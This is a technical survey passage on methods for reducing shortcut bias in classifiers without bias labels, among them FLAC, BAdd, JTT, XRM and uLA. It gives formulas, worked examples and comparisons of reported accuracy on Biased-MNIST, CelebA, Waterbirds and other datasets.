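For the face experiments, Sarridis and colleagues trained their predictors on FairFace, which CGL used as a source of extra images. The race and age predictors were 89.86% and 98.80% accurate on UTKFace, and the gender predictor was 95.79% accurate on CelebA. In *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, a predictor trained on 1% of CelebA's own gender labels, roughly 1,600 images, was equally accurate.

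The age figure is high partly because FLAC follows a set-up that makes the task easy: the two age values are "10 or younger" and "20 or older", with nobody in between. All three figures are averages, and Sarridis and colleagues give no accuracy for individual groups. If the gender predictor's 4.2% error rate held for the blond women in the standard CelebA training set, it would misclassify about 960 of them as men, compared with 1,387 actual blond men in the set.

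The FLAC paper does not explain how the colour predictor for Biased-MNIST was trained. Its general rule for an attribute with clear categories is to use a separate dataset that records the attribute, which here would mean digits with known background colours. An earlier method, SoftCon, from Hong and Yang's *Unbiased Classification Through Bias-Contrastive and Bias-Balanced Learning* (2021), needs no colour labels. Hong and Yang trained a predictor to classify the digit but gave it filters only one pixel wide. The network processes each pixel separately and averages the results, so it cannot detect shapes and has to predict the digit from the colours. They trained it for 80 epochs on the biased images.

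Either recipe should produce an almost perfect colour detector. Hong and Yang's predictor gave nearly identical features to images with the same background colour and widely separated features to images with different colours. Biased-MNIST is therefore a good test of FLAC's training loss but a poor test of how prediction errors affect it.

### Which pairs of images FLAC uses

A classifier that relies on colour treats a 3 on red and a 3 on green as different, and a 3 on green and an 8 on green as alike. It has no trouble with two 3s on red, or with a 3 on red and an 8 on green, because colour gives the right answer there. FLAC acts only on the pairs where the shortcut misleads:

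| Target label | Bias attribute | Example | What FLAC does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | 3 on red, 3 on green | Pulls the features together |
| Different | Same | 3 on green, 8 on green | Pushes the features apart |
| Same | Same | 3 on red, 3 on red | Leaves the pair out |
| Different | Different | 3 on red, 8 on green | Leaves the pair out |

The dataset supplies the target labels, and the predictor has to supply the rest. FLAC measures the similarity of two feature vectors with a function, or kernel, based on the distance between them:

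$$K(u,v)=\frac{1}{1+\lVert u-v\rVert}$$

It equals one for identical vectors and approaches zero as they move apart. Let $b_i$ be the predictor's features for image $i$, taken from the layer before its final output. FLAC decides that images $i$ and $j$ share the attribute if

$$K(b_i,b_j)>\tfrac12\Big(\max_{u,v}K(b_u,b_v)+\min_{u,v}K(b_u,b_v)\Big)$$

where the maximum and minimum run over all pairs in the training batch. The threshold is the midpoint between the most similar pair and the least similar one, so it needs no tuning. It also depends on only those two pairs, and it would split a batch even if every image in it had the same attribute value.

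### The matching loss, with four images

Let $S$ be the set of kept pairs and $h_i$ the main model's features for image $i$. For each image $j$, FLAC turns the similarities to its kept partners into shares that add up to one. It does the same with the predictor's features, but uses dissimilarity:

$$p^{(h)}_{i|j}=\frac{K(h_i,h_j)}{\sum_{k:(k,j)\in S}K(h_k,h_j)},\qquad p^{(b)}_{i|j}=\frac{1-K(b_i,b_j)}{\sum_{k:(k,j)\in S}\big(1-K(b_k,b_j)\big)}$$

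The matching loss measures the gap between the two sets of shares with a formula called the Jeffreys divergence, and training adds it to the ordinary task loss with a weight $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\big(p^{(b)}_{i|j}-p^{(h)}_{i|j}\big)\big(\log p^{(b)}_{i|j}-\log p^{(h)}_{i|j}\big)$$

To reduce it, the main model must find two images similar where the predictor finds them different, and the reverse.

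For example, a batch might contain two 3s on red, one 8 on green and one 3 on green. Only the last image breaks the colour rule. If the predictor's features lie 0.1 apart for images of the same colour and 4 apart for images of different colours, the similarities are 0.91 and 0.20, and the threshold is 0.55. FLAC then keeps three of the six pairs, and all three include the 3 on green.

The predictor's dissimilarities to that image are 0.80 for each 3 on red and 0.09 for the 8 on green, or 47%, 47% and 5% of their total. Suppose the main model relies on colour and its similarities to the image are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. Its shares are then 17%, 17% and 67%, and the matching loss is 2.18. If the model learns to rely on shape and the similarities become 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, the shares become 44%, 44% and 11%, and the loss falls to 0.05.

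Each of the other three images has a single kept partner, the 3 on green. A single partner has a share of 100% under both models, so these images add nothing to the sum. The loss can push the model to prefer shape over colour only when an image has both a kept partner with the same digit in another colour and one with the same colour but another digit. This probably explains the results of an ablation on Biased-MNIST at the 99.9% setting. Accuracy was 20.6% when FLAC kept only pairs with the same digit and different colours, 29.1% when it kept only pairs with the same colour and different digits, and 94.1% when it kept both.

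FLAC needs bias-conflicting images. Without the 3 on green, the example would have no pairs to keep, and Sarridis and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot work if the correlation is perfect. In a batch of 128 from Biased-MNIST, a bias-conflicting image has about 25 partners, half sharing its digit and half its colour. At the 99.9% setting, only about one batch in eight contains a bias-conflicting image. FLAC becomes less effective with batches of 32 or fewer images, presumably because each bias-conflicting image then has only about six partners.

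This scarcity helps explain the size of $\alpha$, which a grid search set at 110 for the 99% version of Biased-MNIST and 10,000 for the 99.9% version. On the face datasets it ranged from 1,000 to 30,000. The best weight seems to depend on the strength of the bias, which someone without bias labels would not know. Too large a weight lowers accuracy only slightly, at least on digits. When colours were assigned at random, a weight of 1,000 reduced accuracy from 99.3% to between 98.2% and 98.9%.

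### What happens without the selection

Sarridis and colleagues report that at most 366 pairs per batch qualified on the 99% version of Biased-MNIST, which they give as 0.022% of all pairs. They count 16,384 pairs in a batch of 128, so the correct figure is 2.2%.

Leaving out the other 98% raised FLAC's score at the 99.9% setting from 28.2% to 94.1%. Among the four images, a loss over every pair would push two 3s on red apart, because they look the same to the predictor, and would pull a 3 on red towards an 8 on green. Both effects work against the task. The selection also raised SoftCon from 65.0% to 84.0%, and it raised a version of another method, FairKL, that works without bias labels from 13.7% to 73.9%. Much of FLAC's advantage over earlier methods on this dataset therefore comes from the choice of pairs.

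### Whether misjudged pairs do harm

Sarridis and colleagues argue that FLAC does not suffer if the predictor misjudges a pair, because the loss still draws images with the same target label together and separates the others. Four mistakes are possible:

| True pair | Predictor's mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same target, different attribute | Judges the attribute the same | FLAC drops an informative pair |
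| Different target, same attribute | Judges the attribute different | FLAC drops an informative pair |
| Same target, same attribute | Judges the attribute different | FLAC keeps a pair that colour alone can satisfy, and pulls it together |
| Different target, different attribute | Judges the attribute the same | FLAC keeps a pair that colour alone can satisfy, and pushes it apart |

The FLAC paper is right that no mistake by the predictor reverses the direction of training. A kept pair with the same target label has a predictor similarity at or below the threshold, and a kept pair with different target labels has one above it, so the loss always gives the larger share to the partner with the same target label. Running the loss over all pairs is harmful because it removes this guarantee.

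But losing informative pairs does hurt debiasing when there are few of them, and the uninformative pairs admitted by mistake dilute those that remain. In the UTKFace experiment on race, the target label (gender) agrees with the bias attribute for 90% of images, so about 18% of pairs are informative. If a predictor is wrong on a tenth of images at random, it misjudges a pair whenever it errs on exactly one of the two images, which also happens 18% of the time. It would lose 18% of the informative pairs and admit 18% of the far more numerous uninformative ones. About half of the kept pairs would then be uninformative.

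FLAC still did well in that experiment, with 92.2% accuracy on bias-conflicting images compared with 79.1% for ordinary training. This resembles SSA's result on CelebA, where Group DRO coped even though half of the predicted group of blond men were women. How much the errors reduced FLAC's accuracy is unknown, because the paper includes no run with true bias labels in place of the predictor.

### Results on digits and faces

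On Biased-MNIST, Sarridis and colleagues combined FLAC with two task losses, cross-entropy and a contrastive loss that pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes other images away. The table shows accuracy on unbiased test images. BC-BB is Hong and Yang's method for datasets that have bias labels.

| Method | 99% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.8% | 79.5% | 62.5% | 11.8% |
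| SoftCon | 95.2% | 93.1% | 88.6% | 65.0% |
| FLAC, cross-entropy | 96.9% | 94.9% | 94.1% | 89.3% |
| FLAC, contrastive | 97.9% | 96.8% | 95.8% | 89.4% |
| FLAC, contrastive, colour jitter | 98.7% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 94.1% |
| BC-BB, true labels, colour jitter | 98.1% | 97.7% | 97.3% | 94.0% |

FLAC without colour labels performs as well as the best method that uses them. Colour jitter, which randomly changes the hue, saturation and brightness of training images, accounts for nearly five points at the hardest setting. It targets this particular bias by making colour a less reliable cue.

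The CelebA results are not comparable with the earlier ones for SSA and BARACK because FLAC uses Hong and Yang's version of the dataset. That version cuts the number of non-blond women from over 70,000 to 1,558 so that gender predicts hair colour for women as well as for men. About 92% of the women are then blond, and 98% of the men are not. In the next table, the first number in each cell is accuracy on a test set balanced between bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images, and the second is accuracy on the bias-conflicting images alone. The FLAC columns use the contrastive loss.

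| Target label | Bias attribute | Ordinary training | BC-BB, true labels | FLAC | FLAC-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | Gender | 79.0 / 59.0 | 91.4 / 87.2 | 91.2 / 88.7 | 87.0 / 84.9 |
| Heavy makeup | Gender | 76.0 / 55.2 | 78.6 / 63.5 | 84.7 / 78.8 | 82.6 / 79.4 |
| Gender | Race | 87.4 / 79.1 | 91.0 / 89.2 | 92.0 / 92.2 | 91.4 / 93.2 |
| Gender | Age | 72.3 / 46.5 | 79.1 / 71.7 | 80.6 / 71.6 | 80.7 / 77.0 |

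The first two rows come from CelebA and the others from UTKFace. FLAC equals or beats BC-BB nearly everywhere, and it leads by more than 15 points on bias-conflicting images in the makeup task. This lead must come from the loss, because BC-BB used better information about gender.

On makeup prediction, FLAC worsened one fairness measure, the sum of the gaps between men and women in false positive and false negative rates. The sum rose from 0.113 with ordinary training to 0.344 with FLAC, even though the model came much closer to predicting makeup equally often for both. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this to a known conflict between the two kinds of fairness measure.

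### FLAC-B: a biased classifier as the predictor

FLAC-B, in the last column, does not use the second dataset. Its predictor is an ordinary classifier trained on the biased images to predict the target label, and FLAC uses this classifier's features as if they described the bias attribute.

With the gender predictor trained on FairFace, FLAC beat FLAC-B on blond hair by 4.2 points on the balanced test set and 3.8 on bias-conflicting images. Training the predictor on attribute labels brought no consistent gain on the other tasks. On makeup it added 2.1 points on the balanced set, which is within the variation between runs, and nothing on bias-conflicting images. On bias-conflicting images, FLAC-B was ahead by 1.0 point for race and 5.4 for age, though the age difference is close to the variation between runs.

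The predictor's accuracy does not explain this pattern. FLAC-B did at least as well as the age predictor, which was 98.8% accurate, and the same gender predictor helped on one CelebA task but barely on the other. A likelier explanation is that FLAC-B tends to act on the images where the shortcut causes an error. If the biased classifier calls a blond man "not blond", its features for him differ from those of blond women, so FLAC-B keeps the pair. If it classifies him correctly, the features are similar and FLAC-B drops the pair. Learning from Failure also emphasises these misclassified images, which may be more useful than a full list of people with the rare attribute.

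So a second dataset is not always worth the effort. FLAC-B is also the only option if nobody can name the bias or list its values. For 9-Class ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad categories, the suspected bias is texture, and the predictor was a BagNet, a network that processes only small patches of the image. FLAC-B raised accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ordinary classifiers usually misclassify, from 30.5% to 37.9%.

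### How a worse predictor affects SoftCon

SoftCon shows how accuracy falls as the predictor gets worse, which neither version of FLAC does. Its loss pulls together images with the same target label and weights each pair by the distance between the two images in the predictor's feature space. For example, two 3s on red get a weight near zero, while a 3 on red and a 3 on green get a large one. SoftCon also trains more often on images whose predictor features differ from those of the rest of their class.

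Hong and Yang deliberately weakened their colour predictor by widening its filters from one pixel to seven, so that it could detect shapes. They measured its quality as the share of images for which it predicted the digit that usually goes with the background colour. The weakest predictors were trained on the less biased data. The table gives SoftCon's accuracy on unbiased test images with the original predictor and with three weakened ones.

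| Colour correlation | Ordinary training | Proper predictor | Quality 53.0% | Quality 34.7% | Quality 21.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 11.8% | 65.0% | 47.8% | 41.3% | 43.2% |
| 99.7% | 62.5% | 88.6% | 68.8% | 64.3% | 58.5% |
| 99.5% | 79.5% | 93.1% | 79.1% | 73.0% | 68.9% |
| 99% | 90.8% | 95.2% | 91.0% | 85.6% | 85.2% |

At the strongest bias, even a bad predictor is much better than none. At the weaker settings, the worst predictor leaves the classifier four to eleven points below ordinary training. Hong and Yang suggest lowering the weight on the SoftCon loss when the predictor is poor. They also suggest that a small set of images with bias labels could help tune this weight, although the method was meant to avoid needing such labels.

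### BAdd: giving the bias to the model during training

Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2025), in *BAdd*, describe another use for a predictor's features, which they first released in 2024. BAdd adds them to the main model's own features just before the last layer. During training, the classifier computes its class probabilities as

$$\hat y=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W(h+b)+\rho\big)$$

where $h$ is the main model's feature vector, $b$ the predictor's, and $W$ and $\rho$ the weights of the last layer.

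The method counters a bias by supplying more of it, because ordinary training gets stuck in a cycle. Once a model has learned to read the digit from the colour, its loss on bias-aligned images is almost zero, so the few bias-conflicting images dominate the next update. That update makes the model rely less on colour, which raises the loss on the far more numerous aligned images, and the following updates restore the shortcut. Sarridis and colleagues showed this by training a model on bias-aligned batches and inserting two bias-conflicting batches every 200 steps. The loss on the aligned images rose sharply after each pair.

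With BAdd, the last layer always receives the colour from $b$. A 3 on red has a low loss whatever $h$ contains, so training does little to make $h$ encode red. For a 3 on green, $b$ indicates the wrong digit, and the model can reduce the loss only by encoding the digit's shape in $h$. When training ends, BAdd removes $b$ and refits the last layer on $h$ alone.

Sarridis and colleagues tested whether the features still encoded colour by recolouring each test digit in ten ways and comparing the resulting feature vectors. At the 99.9% setting, the average cosine similarity between a digit's ten vectors was 0.973 with BAdd and 0.416 with ordinary training, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

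BAdd can handle several biases at once because it adds up the features for each, whereas FLAC handles only one. The comparison includes a version of Biased-MNIST in which both the digit and its background have misleading colours, and the full CelebA training set with gender as the target label and makeup as the bias. All the face results are for bias-conflicting images.

| Test | Ordinary training | FLAC | BAdd |
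|---|---|---|---|
| Biased-MNIST, 99.9% | 11.8% | 89.4% | 91.7% |
| Two colours, 90% | 82.5% | 84.4% | 95.6% |
| Two colours, 99% | 25.5% | 32.4% | 69.5% |
| UTKFace, race | 79.1% | 92.2% | 93.3% |
| UTKFace, age | 46.5% | 71.6% | 73.6% |
| CelebA, lipstick | 91.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% |
| CelebA, heavy makeup | 86.7% | 87.2% | 92.7% |

With one artificial bias, the two methods perform similarly. On the full CelebA set, FLAC gains only half a point over ordinary training. This may be partly because CelebA has several biases, and partly because FLAC's mathematical justification assumes that the bias is equally strong in every class. Cosmetics violate this assumption, since lipstick is common among the women in CelebA and almost absent among the men.

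BAdd's features can come from a predictor trained on another dataset or from true bias labels. On Corrupted-CIFAR10, where the bias is an image texture, Sarridis and colleagues used the true labels because training a predictor was too complicated. BAdd's lead of 1.6 to 6.5 points over FLAC-B on that dataset includes the benefit of those labels.

Prediction errors should hurt BAdd in a way they cannot hurt FLAC. If the predictor labels the red background of a 3 as green, the added features point to the wrong digit, and the loss on an ordinary bias-aligned image becomes large. The model can lower this loss by recognising the digit's shape, but also by encoding red in $h$, which BAdd is supposed to prevent. Where aligned images are ten or a hundred times as common as conflicting ones, even a small error rate could create many such cases. The published comparisons do not vary the predictor's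 accuracy, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### A benchmark that reruns these methods

*VB-Mitigator* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) puts twelve debiasing methods into one code base and runs each five times. The same four authors wrote FLAC and BAdd. CelebA is again the truncated version. UrbanCars shows city and country cars with two misleading cues, the background and an object beside the car. The table gives worst-group accuracy for five of the methods.

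| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, true labels | 48.9 ± 7.6% | 66.4 ± 2.2% | 20.0 ± 14.2% |
| BAdd | 89.0 ± 2.1% | 94.0 ± 0.4% | 84.6 ± 1.4% |
| FLAC | 84.3 ± 3.4% | 91.1 ± 0.5% | 62.6 ± 0.8% |
| SoftCon | 34.3 ± 13.8% | 47.0 ± 6.2% | 34.7 ± 2.8% |
| Learning from Failure | 58.6 ± 6.7% | 94.4 ± 0.3% | 46.9 ± 2.1% |

FLAC does well on the two datasets with a single bias but falls well behind BAdd on UrbanCars, as expected from FLAC's design. The benchmark lists BAdd among the methods that use bias labels, so BAdd's scores do not show how well it would work with a predictor.

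Group DRO's low scores in the table probably reflect the benchmark's settings, which is a reason for caution about the other rows too. Sagawa and colleagues reached 90.5% on Waterbirds with the same method and the same kind of labels. The benchmark used a light penalty on large parameters, and Group DRO does little better than ordinary training without strong regularisation.

The same caution applies to SoftCon. Sarridis and colleagues attribute its instability to its heavy dependence on the predictor, which fits the results with spoiled predictors. But they also multiplied its cross-entropy loss by 0.01 throughout. Hong and Yang used that value for digits but 1 for ImageNet photographs, so on real images the benchmark gave the classification loss a hundredth of the weight they did. On ImageNet-9, another nine-category subset of ImageNet, SoftCon scored only 47.5% on the standard test images,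 while the other methods scored at least 94%.

ImageNet-9 has no bias labels, so the experiment on it used FLAC-B instead of FLAC. One test pastes each object onto a background from a randomly chosen category. FLAC-B classified 86.6% of these images correctly, compared with 88.9% for spectral decoupling, which only penalises large output scores and uses no bias predictor.

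## Using a classifier's own mistakes as bias labels: XRM

FLAC-B takes its bias information from the features of a classifier trained on the biased images. The classifier's mistakes are a simpler source. If it classifies birds mostly by the background, it will tend to get waterbirds on land and landbirds on water wrong, so the images it misclassifies are probably bias-conflicting.

A large network eventually fits all its training images, including the bias-conflicting ones, and then makes no mistakes to use as bias labels.

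### Just Train Twice

*Just Train Twice* (JTT) avoids this by stopping early. It trains a classifier normally for a fixed number of epochs and collects the training images that the classifier gets wrong, called the error set. It then trains a second classifier on a dataset with many copies of each image in the error set and one copy of every other image. The number of copies is a tunable setting.

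On Waterbirds the error set caught 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of it. The paper also gives the rate at which each group is over-represented, from which the approximate composition follows:

| Group | Training images | In the error set | Share of the group caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 0.1% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 69 | 37% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 87.5% |
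| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 13% |

More than half of the error set is therefore bias-aligned. Only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so the first classifier probably predicts "landbird" too often and gets some waterbirds wrong even on water. These images help the second classifier, presumably because repeating them compensates for the shortage of waterbirds. Without them, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. The choice of individual images hardly mattered, since swapping each one for a random image from the same group still gave 86%.

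JTT's weak point is the choice of when to stop training the first classifier. If training stops too late, the classifier has memorised the exceptions and the error set is nearly empty. If it stops too early, its errors are a poor guide to the bias. On Waterbirds, the final accuracy was high when the first stage lasted between 40 and 60 epochs and fell on either side. JTT chooses the epoch by the final classifier's worst-group accuracy on validation images with true bias labels. Tuning on average accuracy, which needs no bias labels, reduced worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. The 40.6% on CelebA is lower than the 47.2% that ordinary training reaches when tuned for the worst group.

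Tuning needs few labels. JTT reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled validation images and 82.2% on CelebA with 993. But SSA reached 88.9% and 86.7% with the same numbers of images.

### How XRM keeps the mistakes visible

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) uses a small simulation to show why memorisation is the obstacle. Each example has a misleading feature that agrees with the label 90% of the time, a reliable feature that the model learns more slowly, and, in one version, random noise unique to that example. Without the noise, the model first learns the misleading feature, then has to switch to the reliable one to fit the remaining 10%. With the noise, it can use each exception's noise to memorise its label, so its training loss reaches zero and it never switches. Training accuracy is perfect in both cases, so the difference shows only on examples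 outside the training set.

*Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) introduces cross-risk minimisation (XRM), which uses held-out predictions. XRM randomly splits the training set into two halves and trains one of two identical networks, the twins, on each half. One twin has therefore never seen a given training image and cannot have memorised it.

Holding out data is not enough, because a twin trained in the ordinary way learns something about the birds as well as the background. Pezeshki and colleagues expect that such twins would classify roughly half of the bias-conflicting images correctly, and those images would end up with the wrong bias label. XRM therefore makes the twins rely more on the bias by changing the target labels during training. For each image, it takes the class that the held-out twin considers most likely, with probability $p$,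 and changes the image's label to that class with probability

$$\Big(p-\frac{1}{K}\Big)\cdot\frac{K}{K-1}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. The formula gives zero for a random guess and one for complete certainty.

Suppose the first twin trains on a picture of a waterbird in front of a forest, and the second twin, which has not trained on it, assigns 90% probability to "landbird". With two classes, the label changes to "landbird" with probability 0.8 at that step. If the second twin assigns only 55%, the probability of a change is 0.1. After the change, the first twin learns to classify the picture as a landbird, so it relies more on the background. It then makes more confident mistakes of the same kind on the second twin's images, and their labels change too. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an echo chamber. Most bias-aligned images keep their labels because the twin that did not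 train on them predicts the same labels.

After training, XRM compares the twins' answers with the original target labels. It labels an image bias-conflicting if either twin gets it wrong and bias-aligned otherwise. The rule also works on validation images, which neither twin has seen. Combining these bias labels with the target labels gives two groups per class. XRM never estimates the bias attribute itself. This makes no difference on Waterbirds, where a bias-conflicting waterbird must be on land, but on Biased-MNIST all nine unusual colours for a digit would fall into one group.

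XRM also chooses the twins' training settings without bias labels, by keeping the pair with the most changed labels at the end of training, on the reasoning that each change marks a confident held-out mistake. On Waterbirds, the number of changed labels closely tracked the final classifier's worst-group accuracy. This number measures reliance on the bias only if the bias causes most of those mistakes. Training the twins takes about as much compute as one ordinary run. Removing either the held-out halves or the label changes made the method much less effective.

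### XRM against true labels and Just Train Twice

Pezeshki and colleagues used XRM's labels both to train with Group DRO and to select models. The table shows worst-group accuracy, which they measured with the true groups. The JTT figures also come from their paper.

| Method | True bias labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 66.4% | 54.3% | 67.9% | 67.2% |
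| JTT | None | 71.2% | 48.3% | 65.1% | 51.0% |
| JTT | Validation set | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 64.3% |
| Group DRO, XRM labels | None | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 72.2% |
| Group DRO, true labels | Training and validation sets | 86.5% | 88.3% | 73.4% | 73.8% |

XRM labels give nearly the same results as true labels on all four datasets. XRM's small lead on Waterbirds means little, because this run of Group DRO with true labels scored about five points below the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reached. When neither method uses true labels, XRM beats JTT by 17 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA.

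The same comparison includes a stronger method than JTT, bias amplification (BAM), which gives each training image an extra variable to absorb whatever the network learns quickly. Without any bias labels, BAM averaged 79.8% over the four datasets, against 80.4% for XRM and 58.9% for JTT.

Over seven datasets, Group DRO averaged 78.1% with XRM labels and 70.1% with human labels. The difference comes entirely from ColorMNIST, where it scored 69.7% with XRM labels and 10.1% with human labels. On the other six datasets, the averages were 79.5% and 80.1%. The human labels for ColorMNIST probably record which of two batches an image came from. In the usual version, colour agrees with the target label for 80% of one batch and 90% of the other, so batch labels would not identify the images where colour and target label disagree.

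Pezeshki and colleagues also used the labels with reweighting and downsampling, which fix each group's weight in advance. The next table shows by how many points worst-group accuracy changed when XRM labels replaced the human ones.

| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | +1.6 | +0.8 | −1.3 | −1.6 |
| Reweighting | −5.3 | −1.5 | −1.1 | −1.2 |
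| Downsampling | −9.4 | −2.8 | +19.6 | −26.5 |

This supports the conjecture that Group DRO is more robust to wrong group labels than methods with fixed weights, since all three methods used the same labels. The evidence is clearest on Waterbirds. The swings of about 20 points on the text datasets seem to come from instability in downsampling, which scored only 52.4% on MultiNLI with human labels.

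XRM can also be run on data without a known bias. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the planes that the twins classified correctly were mostly in blue skies and the deer mostly in green landscapes. The misclassified planes and deer were less typical.

### uLA: a classifier too simple to memorise

*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) introduces unsupervised logit adjustment (uLA), which prevents memorisation by limiting what the biased classifier can learn. The method first trains a network on the images without labels, using self-supervised learning to give similar features to two altered copies of the same picture. It then freezes the network and fits a single linear layer on its features to predict the target label. A linear layer cannot easily memorise individual exceptions, so it tends to use whichever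 feature separates the classes best, which is often the bias in a strongly biased dataset.

This linear classifier's answer, $\hat y_b(x)$, takes the place of the missing bias label. From the training set, uLA estimates $\hat p(y\mid\hat y_b)$, the share of each target label $y$ among images that received a given answer. It trains the main network $h$, which starts from the self-supervised one, with the class probabilities

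$$p(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(h(x)_y+\eta\,\log\hat p\big(y\mid\hat y_b(x)\big)\Big)$$

where $h(x)_y$ is the network's score for class $y$, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. At test time uLA drops the added term and uses $h$ alone.

Suppose that 90% of the images that the linear classifier labels "waterbird" are waterbirds, and $\eta$ is 1. If $h$ gives both classes the same score, the adjusted probabilities for such an image are 90% for waterbird and 10% for landbird. An actual waterbird has a loss of 0.11, so $h$ learns little from it. A landbird has a loss of 2.30, and to raise its probability to 50%, $h$ must score "landbird" 2.2 higher than "waterbird", which requires evidence that the linear classifier missed, such as the shape of the bird. BAdd works on the same principle, but it adds the bias predictor's features, whereas uLA adds a correction to the scores.

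For model selection, uLA groups the validation images by target label and by the biased linear classifier's prediction, computes the accuracy in each group, and keeps the model with the highest average across groups. On tasks with few classes, it uses the lowest group accuracy instead of the average. The biased classifier must not fit the data too well, because if its predictions were always right, they would match the labels in every group and the criterion would reduce to ordinary accuracy. Tsirigotis and colleagues checked this on Corrupted-CIFAR10 with two hyperparameter searches. The criterion's correlation with accuracy on balanced test data was 0.82 when the biased classifier used self-supervised features and 0.69 when it came from ordinary supervised training, though the confidence intervals overlap slightly.

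Without bias labels, uLA reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds (standard deviation 1.5 points) and 86.5% on CelebA (3.7 points). On Corrupted-CIFAR10 with 1% bias-conflicting images, it reached 62.5% on balanced test data, compared with 25.8% for ordinary training and 38.3% for Group DRO with true bias labels. The Group DRO score came from another paper, and uLA had the advantage of self-supervised pretraining. Pretraining does not explain all of uLA's lead, because ordinary training gained little from it on this dataset. On CelebA and Corrupted-CIFAR10, replacing the linear classifier's predictions with true bias labels made little difference.

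Tsirigotis and colleagues also built a dataset with entire groups missing from the training set. The task is to recognise the shape of an object held by a robot arm, and each shape appears in only some of the colours in the training set. With two colours per shape, a third of the balanced test images show combinations from the training set. Ordinary training scored 31.9%, Group DRO 31.2% and uLA 59.6%. Reweighting cannot help a group that has no training images. uLA was far behind a version with true colour labels, so its linear classifier had not recovered the colours well, and its gain came from the pretraining.

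### Later methods

Bayat and colleagues combine the two approaches in memorisation-aware training (MAT). MAT uses XRM's held-out predictions to shift the main model's class scores, much as uLA does, without forming groups or running Group DRO. They also measured how much performance drops when models are selected with inferred labels. The table compares the same method with true and inferred validation labels.

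| Validation labels for MAT | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 88.1% | 90.5% | 74.6% | 74.0% |
| Inferred by XRM | 88.1% | 89.9% | 73.0% | 68.1% |

Inferred labels cost almost nothing on the image datasets but nearly six points on CivilComments.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* builds the mistakes into the classifier's structure. Its neural classification trees split each class into an "easy" branch for the images that the model gets right and a "hard" branch for the rest, then train a separate output for each branch and may split again. The method chooses the tree's depth based on the lowest validation accuracy among its own predicted groups. The hard branches contained 82% of the landbirds on water, 74% of the waterbirds on land and 73% of the blond men.

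The paper also derives how many of a biased classifier's mistakes should be bias-conflicting. If the bias agrees with the target label for a share $\rho$ of images, and the classifier departs from the bias on a share $\epsilon$ of them, the bias-conflicting share of its mistakes is

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho+(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho=0.95$ and $\epsilon=0.02$, this share is 72%. The share in JTT's error set on Waterbirds was only about 46%. The formula assumes that the classifier departs from the bias equally often in every group, which does not hold when the classifier also favours the more common class.

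Kumar looks for signs of memorisation in a fully trained network, so there is no stopping epoch to choose. The idea is that the network handles bias-aligned images with one shared rule but fits each exception through details of that image, so a small disturbance should affect the exceptions more. Kumar blurs every training image enough to destroy fine detail and flags those whose predicted class changes. On Waterbirds, the test flagged 70.7% of the landbirds on water and 69.6% of the waterbirds on land, compared with 7.3% and 3.5% of the two large groups. Of the 462 images flagged, 169 were bias-conflicting.

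Kumar then retrained the network with equal total weight on the flagged and unflagged images of each class. This raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. Almost all the improvement was on waterbirds on land. Accuracy on landbirds on water rose only from 77.8% to 81.0%, compared with 89.7% with true labels. About half of the flagged waterbirds were really on land, but only a third of the flagged landbirds were on water, which may explain the difference. The experiment used one dataset and one random seed, and Kumar did not test other amounts of blur.

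Impure groups limit any method that resamples from them. JTT's error set on CelebA contains roughly 1,300 blond men and 10,600 blond women, so even a batch of blond portraits drawn entirely from it would be only 11% men. Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2025), in *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning*, propose a way past this limit. They split each class by how confident an ordinary classifier is in the correct label, and draw one batch with the dataset's natural bias and another with more of the low-confidence images. The model then moves in the direction

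$$\nabla\mathcal L_{lb}+\beta\,\big(\nabla\mathcal L_{lb}-\nabla\mathcal L_{b}\big)$$

where $\mathcal L_b$ and $\mathcal L_{lb}$ are the losses on the biased and less biased batches, and $\beta$ sets how far to extrapolate. If the first batch had 6% men among its blond portraits and the second 11%, a $\beta$ of about 8 would imitate a batch with equal numbers of men and women. So large a factor would probably also magnify the noise in the gradients.

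Some recent methods, such as *ProME*, still need true bias labels for validation. The next table lists methods that use none at any stage, with the worst-group accuracy each paper reports.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| XRM with Group DRO | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| uLA | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| MAT | 88.1% | 89.9% |
| Neural classification trees | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| Kumar's blur test | 80.8% | – |

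The first four are within about four points of one another on each dataset, which is a small gap given that the papers used different training set-ups.

### Why the data cannot identify the bias

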